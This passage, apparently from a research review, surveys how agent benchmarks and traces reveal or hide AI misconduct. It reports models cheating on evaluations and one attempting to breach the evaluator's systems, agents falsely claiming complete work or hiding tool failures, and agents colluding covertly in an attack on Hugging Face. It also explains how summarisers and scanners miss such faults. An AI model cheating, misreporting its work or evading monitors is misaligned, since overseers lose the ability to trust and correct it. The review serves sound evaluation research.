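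Even an accurate test score may hide the kind of failure that matters most to a business. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 sound τ-Bench tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores for solving a task five times out of five, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in to the customer. A check of the final database state would normally fail a run with an unauthorised refund, but it would also fail a run in which the agent correctly refused the refund and then booked the wrong seat. An airline with persistent customers would want to know which of these mistakes an agent tends to make. The sample is small and a model judge identified the violations, so the comparison is better as an illustration than as a measurement of either model.

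A failing score can also hide dangerous conduct. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had tested for cheating sometimes attempted a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. The tests were simulated hacking exercises, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

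AISI's cheating rates are much higher than most of CAISI's, but they count attempts, whereas CAISI's percentages count only cheating that produced a successful solution. CAISI found that attempts were far more common than successes. AISI reviews the traces behind its published capability results by hand, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. A failed attempt doesn't change the score, so an evaluator can ignore it if they are interested only in ability, but not if they are interested in conduct.

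In one of AISI's cases, a configuration error made an exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Someone who saw only the result would have judged the run an ordinary failure, the same as if the model had given up after a few minutes.

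### Correct results and broken procedures

The cases so far are mostly rare, or they concern hacking exercises. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that customer service agents often pass a benchmark while breaking procedure. The researchers ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in τ-Bench. GPT-5 then judged each run using the company's policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript. It checked whether the agent's actions followed the policy, and whether its statements about the policy, the data and its own actions were true. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. The researchers counted a successful run as "corrupt" if it failed any of these six tests.

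| Agent | Retail: benchmark success | Retail: success without a violation | Airline: benchmark success | Airline: success without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The share of successes with a hidden violation ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral on airline tasks. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark but lower once Cao and colleagues excluded these corrupt successes. A company choosing between the two by benchmark score would have picked Mistral, which broke procedure more often.

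On the airline tasks, more than half of these violations were statements that conflicted with the policy, the data the agent had retrieved or its own actions. Actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35%, depending on the model. Mistral, for example, miscalculated refunds and made up flight details. A person reading the conversation alongside the written policy could have caught an invented rule, but would also have needed the tool results to recognise an invented price.

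Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. But they did not check the runs that GPT-5 had cleared, so the check doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and came out best, which could be partly due to self-preference.

The count also treats a badly described rule and an unauthorised cancellation as equally serious. Some violations may result from flaws in the benchmark. In the nine airline tasks whose expected solution contradicts the policy, an agent that followed that solution would pass but be counted as violating the policy. The results therefore give stronger support to the general finding that state checks miss many procedural faults in this kind of work than to any exact rate.

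### When is the result enough?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether its success would survive a small change in the task or the scaffold. A reasonable objection is that results are what finally matter, and that evaluators should not dictate the route because succeeding by an unforeseen one is a sign of ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses a test with real use. Their reply is convincing for benchmarks, but less so for an agent already at work when the user wants the result itself and can check it completely. In that case, the trace matters only if the route has value or risk of its own.

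For some tasks, almost nothing that matters goes unseen. If a user wants a chart in a spreadsheet, and a program can confirm that the chart is right and the rest of the file is intact, it rarely matters whether the agent clicked through menus or wrote a script. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches on 343 tasks, where the same checks of the final state could score both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks by operating the screen, in 622 seconds on average, and 67.2% by typing commands and running scripts, in 141 seconds. A judge that expected menu clicks would have marked down the scripts for no good reason.

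The steps an agent takes matter in themselves when they can harm someone or break an obligation without changing the result that the evaluator measures. Examples include the skipped eligibility check, a false statement to a customer who will act on it, and an attack on the evaluator's own systems, which has consequences for other people whether or not the agent solves its exercise.

Evaluators can detect some of these faults by measuring more of the end state, for instance by using a program to compare every file before and after the run. But even a complete inspection would not reveal a failed attack that left no mark, or show whether the agent worked out an answer or copied it.

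Whether an agent's method is acceptable can also depend on the purpose of the judgement. If an agent fixes a broken program by finding a repair that someone has already published, the developer may be delighted, but an evaluator who wants to measure skill at repairing software learns little from the run. For this reason, CAISI's definition of cheating depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

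Better benchmarks can block many shortcuts in advance. SWE-bench Verified restores its tests before grading, so agents that edited them gained nothing. When Zhu and colleagues applied their recommendations to CVE-Bench, they removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues accept that such improvements help but doubt that designers can foresee every exploit, particularly as tasks grow longer and agents more capable. CAISI's experience supports that doubt, since it searched the logs and found brute-force solutions that the scorer had been accepting.

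An evaluator can also score the result and use the trace to decide whether the score should count. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does this in a test of agents that try to improve on published machine-learning results in the sciences. A separate agent computes the score on data that the working agent cannot reach, and an auditing agent inspects every trace for attempts to game the evaluation. Auditing only a few traces would take less work, but CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If 0.2% of runs contain a successful shortcut, the rate of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, a random sample of 100 traces has only an 18% chance of including one. An evaluator would have to read about 1,500 traces for a 95% chance.

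## How accurate are agents' reports of their own work?

Few people who give work to an agent have time to read its trace, so many rely on the agent's self-report to decide whether to accept the work. Researchers have begun to check self-reports against traces, but their results are hard to compare because a self-report can mislead in several ways and each study counts only some of them.

If the agent in the refund example skipped the eligibility check, "I confirmed that the order qualifies" is an overclaim, while "I have refunded 80 euros" is true but omits the skipped check. A claim can also go beyond the evidence. If the order had two items and the agent checked only one, the trace neither contradicts nor establishes the claim that the order qualifies. A judge can find a false statement by comparing it with the trace, but to recognise a harmful omission, the judge must also know what the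 reader needed to be told.

### Unfinished reviews

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents long, tedious work and examined how they described it. In each of the five tasks in their benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent must review 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief, for example on the security of a billing service or the soundness of 240 mathematical proofs. The prompt asks the agent to state the scope of its review. Nothing in the environment is broken, and the files fit within each commercial model's context window.

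Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as opened if the results of the agent's tool calls included even one line that occurs only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the reports from those 774 runs with the lists of unopened files. In 409 runs (52.8%) the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In 213 (27.5%) it made no such claim but didn't mention the unopened files, and in 152 (19.6%) it admitted that the review was partial. Smyth and colleagues call both the explicit claims and the omissions "misleading". By that definition, 80.4% of incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs produced misleading reports. The count probably misses some false claims, because the judge didn't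 examine runs in which the agent had opened every file. In 17.8% of those runs the agent covered less than half of the lines, so a claim to have read everything in full would also have been false.

Some explicit claims were far from the truth. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading even though their statements were true. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group it had not read.

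Which models look most honest depends on whether omissions are counted along with false claims. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok-4.6 failed to mention the unfinished work in another 65.9% of its incomplete runs, while Claude Opus 5 always mentioned it or made an explicit false claim. Counting both, Grok-4.6 misled the reader in 75.6% of its incomplete runs and Claude Opus 5 in 59.0%, the lowest rate of the twelve.

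Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files to find out whether the misleading reports hid anything important.

| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
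| Left files unopened and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Unread lines explain most of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim didn't cause the misses, but it removes the reader's reason to look further. Agents that admitted a gap let their readers know that the review was partial, though they missed even more defects, partly because many of those runs were reviews of proofs, where defects were harder to spot.

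Smyth and colleagues also tested whether more thorough work leads to more honest reports. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, they told the agent to pass parts of the reading to other agents, called subagents, in half the runs and forbade it in the other half. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 in 600 to 195 in 600. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. Users would still have been better off with delegation, because the total number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183.

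These rates describe demanding reviews and shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They tested the jobs mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, which may have biased the results against that model. They had the judge assess each run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs. This shows that the judge was consistent, but checking its accuracy would require comparing its verdicts with human ones.

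### Impossible tasks and failed ones

An agent could have finished every review in OverclaimBench, but *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what agents report when they can't do what the user asked. The researchers built 200 tasks around broken tools and missing or unsuitable files, and tested 11 models on them. In one type of task, the agent must answer a question from an attached file, but every tool that could read the file returns an error. Because the researchers had blocked the file themselves, they could treat any answer that mentioned neither the error nor another source as misleading, without checking the trace.

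The share of such answers ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another type of task, the researchers placed a readable file with a similar name beside the unreadable one, and GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without saying so in 90% of cases. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves and saved it as if it were the original.

Guo and colleagues use "upward deception" for any run that looks successful in the agent's report but unsuccessful in its trace, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. The term comes from research on employees who hide failures from their superiors. Some of the concealment may come from the task format, since some tasks required a multiple-choice answer, which leaves little room to report a broken tool. Guo and colleagues found more concealment when the output format was strict. Instructions designed to prevent concealment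 helped only a little.

Agents also falsely claim success on tasks that nobody has sabotaged. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* covers 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. False successes, in which the end state contradicts the agent's claim of completion, made up 45% of failed runs on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. The total was 616, or 6.2% of all runs. A program identified false successes from phrases such as "has been processed" in the agent's closing message, and human readers agreed with the program on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failed runs.

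On telecom tasks, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of their failures. The simulated customer in these tasks can check for itself whether the agent's actions worked, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, so this one domain isn't enough to establish that the customer's check explains the low rate.

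The same work found a much higher rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as calendars and online shops. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, and they recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure covers only runs in which the agent could choose either status and recorded one. It excludes runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status, and runs from two agent designs that always record "success" when they finish.

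### What agents tell real developers

Benchmarks let researchers control the task, but the user is simulated or absent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. A language model searched the conversations for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by saying that something worked when the developer found that it didn't.

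That percentage is a share of developers' complaints, not of all sessions. It leaves out false claims that developers didn't notice or worked around without complaining. Complaints about self-reports made up a growing share of the total between February 2025 and April 2026, but complaints of all kinds became rarer, so the growth doesn't show that false reports became more frequent. The rise was no longer statistically clear in either group when Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately.

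More than a quarter of these sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions whose developers agreed to have their work logged. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat to count inaccurate reports, whether or not a developer had complained. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where possible, which gave them 435 reports on the agent's own work. One researcher compared every report with the conversation and tool results that preceded it, and another checked the verdicts.

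Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24% of the total. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or didn't establish it, and they didn't count omissions. This percentage gives the same weight to a long report with one wrong detail as to a false announcement that the whole job is done. The rate is lower when measured by claim, since the figures they give for their detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

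Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted these by what went wrong into four categories with eleven subtypes, and some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities; wrong accounts of actions; wrong results of checks | The agent adds four files to a list of six and reports a total of 14 |
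| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | The agent reports a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the old one |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Unfinished work called complete; promised conditions not handled; an intermediate result treated as proof that everything works | The agent passes 225 tests and reports "Done", but has sent the work to the wrong place |
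| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unproven causes; incorrect rules | The agent presents a guess about why an audio player is silent as an established fact |

Users notice overstated success easily, which may be partly why it is the most common inaccuracy found in agents' reports. Someone who tries a feature and finds it broken will complain, but may not challenge a wrong explanation of why it broke.

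Most of these errors occur alongside real work. In the example with 225 tests, the tests did pass and the agent did send its changes somewhere, so a judge looking for signs of honest effort in the trace would have found plenty. To catch the error, the judge had to compare where the changes went with where the user had asked for them to go. In cases like this, dealing with the problem after a challenge typically took three more user turns, and one case in ten took nine or more.

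Yang and colleagues then built a detector that makes such comparisons automatically. FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, receives the report and the part of the trace that precedes it. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for the relevant records, and returns a verdict on each claim with the evidence. It uses the taxonomy as a guide to what to look for, such as a test result that belongs to an older version. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

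| | FaithDetector | Same model, simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| False alarm rate | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Youden's J (recall minus false alarm rate) | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The trace was available in both conditions, so access alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison also can't show that the taxonomy was responsible, because FaithDetector had a set procedure and a required answer format as well. FaithDetector's recall may be lower in practice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own annotations may share errors with the detector and that some claims never entered the list they scored.

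FaithDetector sometimes flagged claims that had enough evidence. One agent reported that installing a software package had created a file. The trace showed that the file was absent before the installation and that the installation succeeded, and that command normally creates the file. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards.

### What short reports leave out

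Neither the 37.24% figure nor the detector covers omissions. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) tried to measure them across all 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls in the version of SWE-chat they used. They took the agent's last message in each session as its report, had a language model list the claims in it, and matched each claim to an action in the trace. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

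A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so this may be a less serious failure of disclosure than it sounds. The typical session contained 59 actions and the typical report four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so even a perfect report of four claims on 59 actions would have scored no more than 6.8%. This method counts "I updated all twelve files" as one action, although the sentence accounts for twelve.

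A second measure has a similar limit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading or writing a file. These lists had an average F1 of 0.20 when compared with the trace. But omissions lower F1, so a list of four correct actions would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59 actions.

A short report is a problem when it leaves out something that would change the reader's decision. The refund agent can leave out that it read the refund policy twice, but not that it skipped the eligibility check. Counting actions gives both omissions the same weight. OverclaimBench comes closer to counting the harmful ones, because its prompts include a question about the scope of the review, so an agent that doesn't mention 85 unopened files has withheld part of the answer.

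Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the share of thin reports differed by only 1.6 percentage points between sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code and sessions where they didn't. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a report's length about whether the work needs correcting.

They also tried to measure false claims, but the measure proved unreliable. Simple matching rules compared claims with the trace, and a language model judged those the rules couldn't settle. This method classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. The researchers then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims and the human coder 36. The two agreed on 55, for a kappa of 0.185, not far above chance. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the human coder rejected.

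For example, one agent reported that all tests passed, though its trace contained searches of the test files but no command that ran them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe 35.3% as a lower bound, since the model erred mostly in the agent's favour, and they draw no conclusions from it. The hand check supports that caution, because it suggests that the true figure is higher but agreement was too poor to show by how much.

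The 35.3% doesn't confirm the similar figure of 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found, because one is a share of claims and the other a share of reports. The data also overlap, since both studies use SWE-chat. Most SWE-chat sessions involve a single product, Anthropic's Claude Code, and all the developers chose to publish their logs.

### Does rewarding apparent success cause overclaiming?

Training could encourage false reports. Suppose a grader reads only the agent's brief on the 240 proofs, and gives the agent 10 points for claiming a complete review or 5 for admitting a gap. Training also penalises long runs, so the agent loses 5 points if it reads all 240 proofs and 1 point if it reads 40. The agent then scores 5 for reading every proof and saying so, 4 for reading 40 and admitting the gap, and 9 for reading 40 and claiming a complete review.

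| What the agent does | Reward if the grader reads only the brief | Reward if a false claim earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and reports it | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Reads 40 proofs and admits it | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Reads 40 proofs and claims to have read all | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The false claim gets the highest score when the grader can't check it, and the honest admission gets the lowest. This is a version of the problem Lang and colleagues analysed, in which the agent gains by changing what the evaluator sees. A grader with access to the trace could reverse that ranking.

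Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents could learn to overstate their work even if the grader is never fooled. If every training task is short enough for the agent to finish, finished work and claims of finished work always occur together, so the reward can't teach the agent which of them matters. The difference appears only when users assign longer jobs. Showing the grader the trace wouldn't solve this unless developers also trained on tasks that agents tend to leave unfinished.

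Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the evidence from elsewhere is indirect. They report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts, but outsiders can't easily check a developer's account of its own training. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to simulate the results of tool calls. During training, it began to insert assurances of success into its simulated results, which raised the judge's scores without making the simulations more accurate. This shows that a judge that favors confident language can shape what a model writes, although this model was simulating tools, not reporting on its own work. Tang and colleagues offer the reward explanation only as a hypothesis.

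Overclaiming may also have causes unrelated to reward. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions implied by each report with the agent's stated plan and with the trace. When the agent had followed its plan, the report tended to match the trace. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the trace. An agent that bases its report partly on what it meant to do would make false claims even if it had never been rewarded for them. The comparison is coarse, since it uses only six broad types of action and reports with about four claims each, and it doesn't show why the reports differ from the traces.

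The reward explanation is plausible but unproven. To separate it from the other possible causes, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks and compare their false claims. One copy's grader would read only the report, while the other's would check the report against the trace.

### Can training make reports honest?

OpenAI has tried to correct this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after it introduced this training, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. This suggests that learning to admit a task is impossible may not carry over to admitting that a possible task is unfinished. However, nobody has tested the same models without the training, so it may still have had some effect.

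If training only penalises false claims, an agent can avoid penalties by claiming almost nothing, so a reward for honesty also has to avoid favouring silence. Yang and colleagues propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it faithfully, and one that hedges so much that it withdraws true claims. A sound method would give all three the same mark for the task and give the faithful report the highest mark for reporting.

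OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that scores a model's answer separately from its report on that answer. After the model answers, the developer instructs it to write a "confession" in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it earned by cheating and gains more for the admission.

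In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look correct. In its confession, it reported failing to meet the requirement.

In a later post quoted by Willison (2026), Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare the method to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in and collect the reward. The reward for the confession has to stay separate from the reward for the answer. If developers used confessions to take away the reward for the answer, the model would again have a reason to hide its faults.

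OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations, and if it did so in a tenth of them, 44%. An evaluator deciding how far to trust a confession needs to know the share of violations that go unconfessed and the rate at which the model confesses to faults it did not commit.

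OpenAI also tested the method by training the model with a weak grader that it could fool, using the same grader for the answers and the confessions. The model's answers earned higher scores from the grader while becoming less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate and by the end reported nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a coherent invented one. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small, and OpenAI, which developed the method, describes the work as a proof of concept.

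Confessions don't stop the misconduct or correct the answer the user reads. An agent could still tell its user that it had read all 240 proofs and admit the truth only when the developer asked for a confession.

Confessions also can't reveal an error that the model hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions were of this kind, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The agent that reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" may have sincerely believed it, but comparing its report with the trace would have helped, because the recorded result showed the older version.

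Some errors are hard to detect from either a confession or the trace. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In some of its reports, the model restated the step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the proof line by line. They suspect the model recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory without checking the written proof. Such a model would have nothing to admit if asked for a confession. The trace would confirm that it had opened the file, so a judge would have to check the proof itself to find the mistake.

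## What is lost when another model summarises the trace?

A company that can't rely on its agents' self-reports can have another model read the traces and describe what happened. Although that model is describing another agent's work rather than its own, it can still leave out the step that matters or make it look harmless.

Evaluators use models to summarise traces because there is too much text for people to read. Most of the 6,390 hacking traces that the UK AI Security Institute reviewed were 100 to 800 messages long, and many contained more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 4,260 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read 6,390 traces of 10,000 words each.

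The simplest remedy is one summary of the whole run. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses summaries of coding runs with four fields: the goal, what the agent explored, its edits and an overview of its path.

A model can also summarise the summaries. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model first condenses each interaction, which may fill hundreds of pages, into a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). It then combines many of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that cites typical interactions. This can expose misuse that no single trace would show. For example, a request to click a button on a website may be part of a test or one of thousands of fake clicks that defraud an advertiser.

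Scanners are narrower than summaries because each one answers a fixed question about every trace, such as whether the agent refused the task. A scanner may also quote the passage that supports its answer. It can be a language model or a simple program that searches for particular words.

### One bad step among 300

Suppose a support agent handles 50 refund requests with six calls each, which gives a trace of 300 steps. The eligibility tool approves 49 of the refunds. For the 37th request, it returns "not eligible: outside the refund window" at step 220, and the agent pays 80 euros anyway at step 221.

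| What the judge reads | What the judge can tell |
|---|---|
| Summary: "The agent verified each customer, checked eligibility and issued 50 refunds." | Nothing is wrong, as far as the judge can see, although every statement is true |
| Summary: "The agent issued 50 refunds and used its discretion on one late request." | One request was unusual, but the judge doesn't learn that the tool had rejected it |
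| Summary: "The agent issued 50 refunds, including one that the eligibility tool had rejected (steps 220–221)." | The agent broke the procedure, and the judge can confirm it by reading two steps |
| Scanner asked about refunds without approval: "Yes, steps 220–221" | The same fault, but nothing about any other kind |
| Scanner asked about refusals: "No" | Nothing about the fault |

The first summary would be just as accurate for a run in which all 50 orders qualified, so a judge that reads only this summary can't tell the two runs apart. Anyone testing a summariser should therefore use paired runs, as Mohammadi did, and check whether the judge flags the faulty run's summary more often than the clean run's.

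Each additional layer of summarising can omit the fault. If the first summary mentions the bad payment 90% of the time, and the second keeps 80% of those mentions, the final reader learns of it only 72% of the time.

Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long traces because models often overlook material in the middle of a long text, but splitting can separate a step from the context needed to interpret it. A scanner that reads only step 221 will find an ordinary payment. It also needs step 220 to detect that the tool had rejected the refund.

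Developers can tell the summariser what to keep. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the errors behind failed runs, has a model condense each step to three lengths. Its instructions require the model to keep prohibitions and preconditions, such as "must do Y first", even in the shortest version. That should preserve the rule that the agent must confirm eligibility before it pays. But the judge also needs the tool's answer, and the developer has to foresee which details will matter.

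Another option is to shorten the trace with fixed rules instead of a model. The system in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) keeps an entry for every step but cuts repeated text and long tool results until the trace fits in 50,000 characters. It reserves more space for results that look like errors or warnings. The rejection at step 220 might not get this extra space, because the eligibility tool worked normally.

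In the system's own tests, error messages revealed little. A version that relied only on each step's status found problems in 9 of 29 failed retail runs, while GPT-5-mini found problems in 26 of them by reading the shortened traces. Every run had failed, so the test can't measure the false alarm rate. It also didn't include GPT-5-mini reading the full traces, so it can't show what was lost by shortening them.

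### Checking a scanner against people

Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step procedure for scanning traces. An evaluator defines the purpose of the analysis, organises the logs in a database, reads some of them, turns the broad question into specific signals, builds a scanner, checks it against human labels and uses the results.

They illustrate the procedure with hacking exercises on which a model had scored unexpectedly badly. When they read some of the failed runs, they saw that the agent had declined important steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few more cases but missed refusals in other wording. They then wrote a prompt for a language model to sort the runs into four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. This scanner read whole traces, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials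 the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they clarified its role in the prompt.

On 400 samples labelled by a researcher, the scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner but credits the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model produced them. The F1 could be lower on runs where refusals are rare. Dubois and colleagues then widened one category to include agents that abandon a task by calling it unsolvable, and retested the scanner on the same samples. New samples would have been a stricter test, since the researchers had already used the original ones to guide the correction.

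They also advise evaluators to review traces that the scanner did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 20 of 1,000 traces, and a person confirms all 20. The scanner's precision is high, but its recall is still unknown. If the person then reads a random tenth of the other 980 and finds two faulty runs, the scanner has probably missed about 20 in total, and its recall is about 0.50. Ideally, the people who label the traces don't know which ones the scanner flagged. Evaluators should repeat the check whenever they change the model behind the scanner.

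Scanners commonly make the error of reporting something that is not in the trace. Requiring the scanner to quote its evidence helps with this, because a reader can look up the quotation and reject the claim if it isn't there. Quotations help less with omissions, because the scanner can't quote a passage it overlooked.

Scanners work best on explicit signals. A program can reliably find a standard error message such as "command not found", and a language model can recognise most plain refusals. Sometimes a simple count is enough. The UK AI Security Institute noticed that about 30% of one model's traces were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of the same refusal.

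Dubois and colleagues report less promising results on subtler signals, and they leave open how trace length affects reliability. The bad refund is a subtle case because no single sentence in the trace reveals it, so the scanner has to compare a tool result with the next action. A score of 0.998 on refusals is therefore weak evidence of how well a scanner would find it.

Published scans don't always include validation. To look for patterns such as agents gradually giving up, the UK AI Security Institute used a model that read one message at a time and could not see the tool calls. The institute called this method rudimentary and accepted the results as accurate without checking them against human labels.

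CAISI contributed to the seven-step guide. Its April 2026 post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, presents such tools as a way for evaluators to find faulty measurements as agents work for longer. The post also describes CAISI's advice on the design of Inspect Scout, the free software in the guide's examples, but gives no new data on accuracy.

### When the analyst takes the agent's side

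A summary can include the bad step and still mislead the reader about what that step meant. METR encountered this problem while investigating a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents. About 1,200 agents taking a hacking test found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of tokens long. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often passed parts of it to other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect.

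METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose trace it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project, with an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. The analyst reported the episode but did not make clear that the agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change and the project's owner might have too.

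This example suggests that a second opinion from the same model is a weak check, since both analysts leaned the same way. A check for missing events would not have caught the error either, because the account included the event. METR's finding is a warning from experienced investigators, but METR doesn't report how often the problem occurred.

The analysts also made plainer mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. The investigators tried to check samples of the work by hand, but many passages made little sense without the surrounding trace. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but they could not rule it out. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

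METR believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody could have read all the traces in the time available, so without the model's analysis most of them would have gone unread.

### Do judges do worse with a summary?

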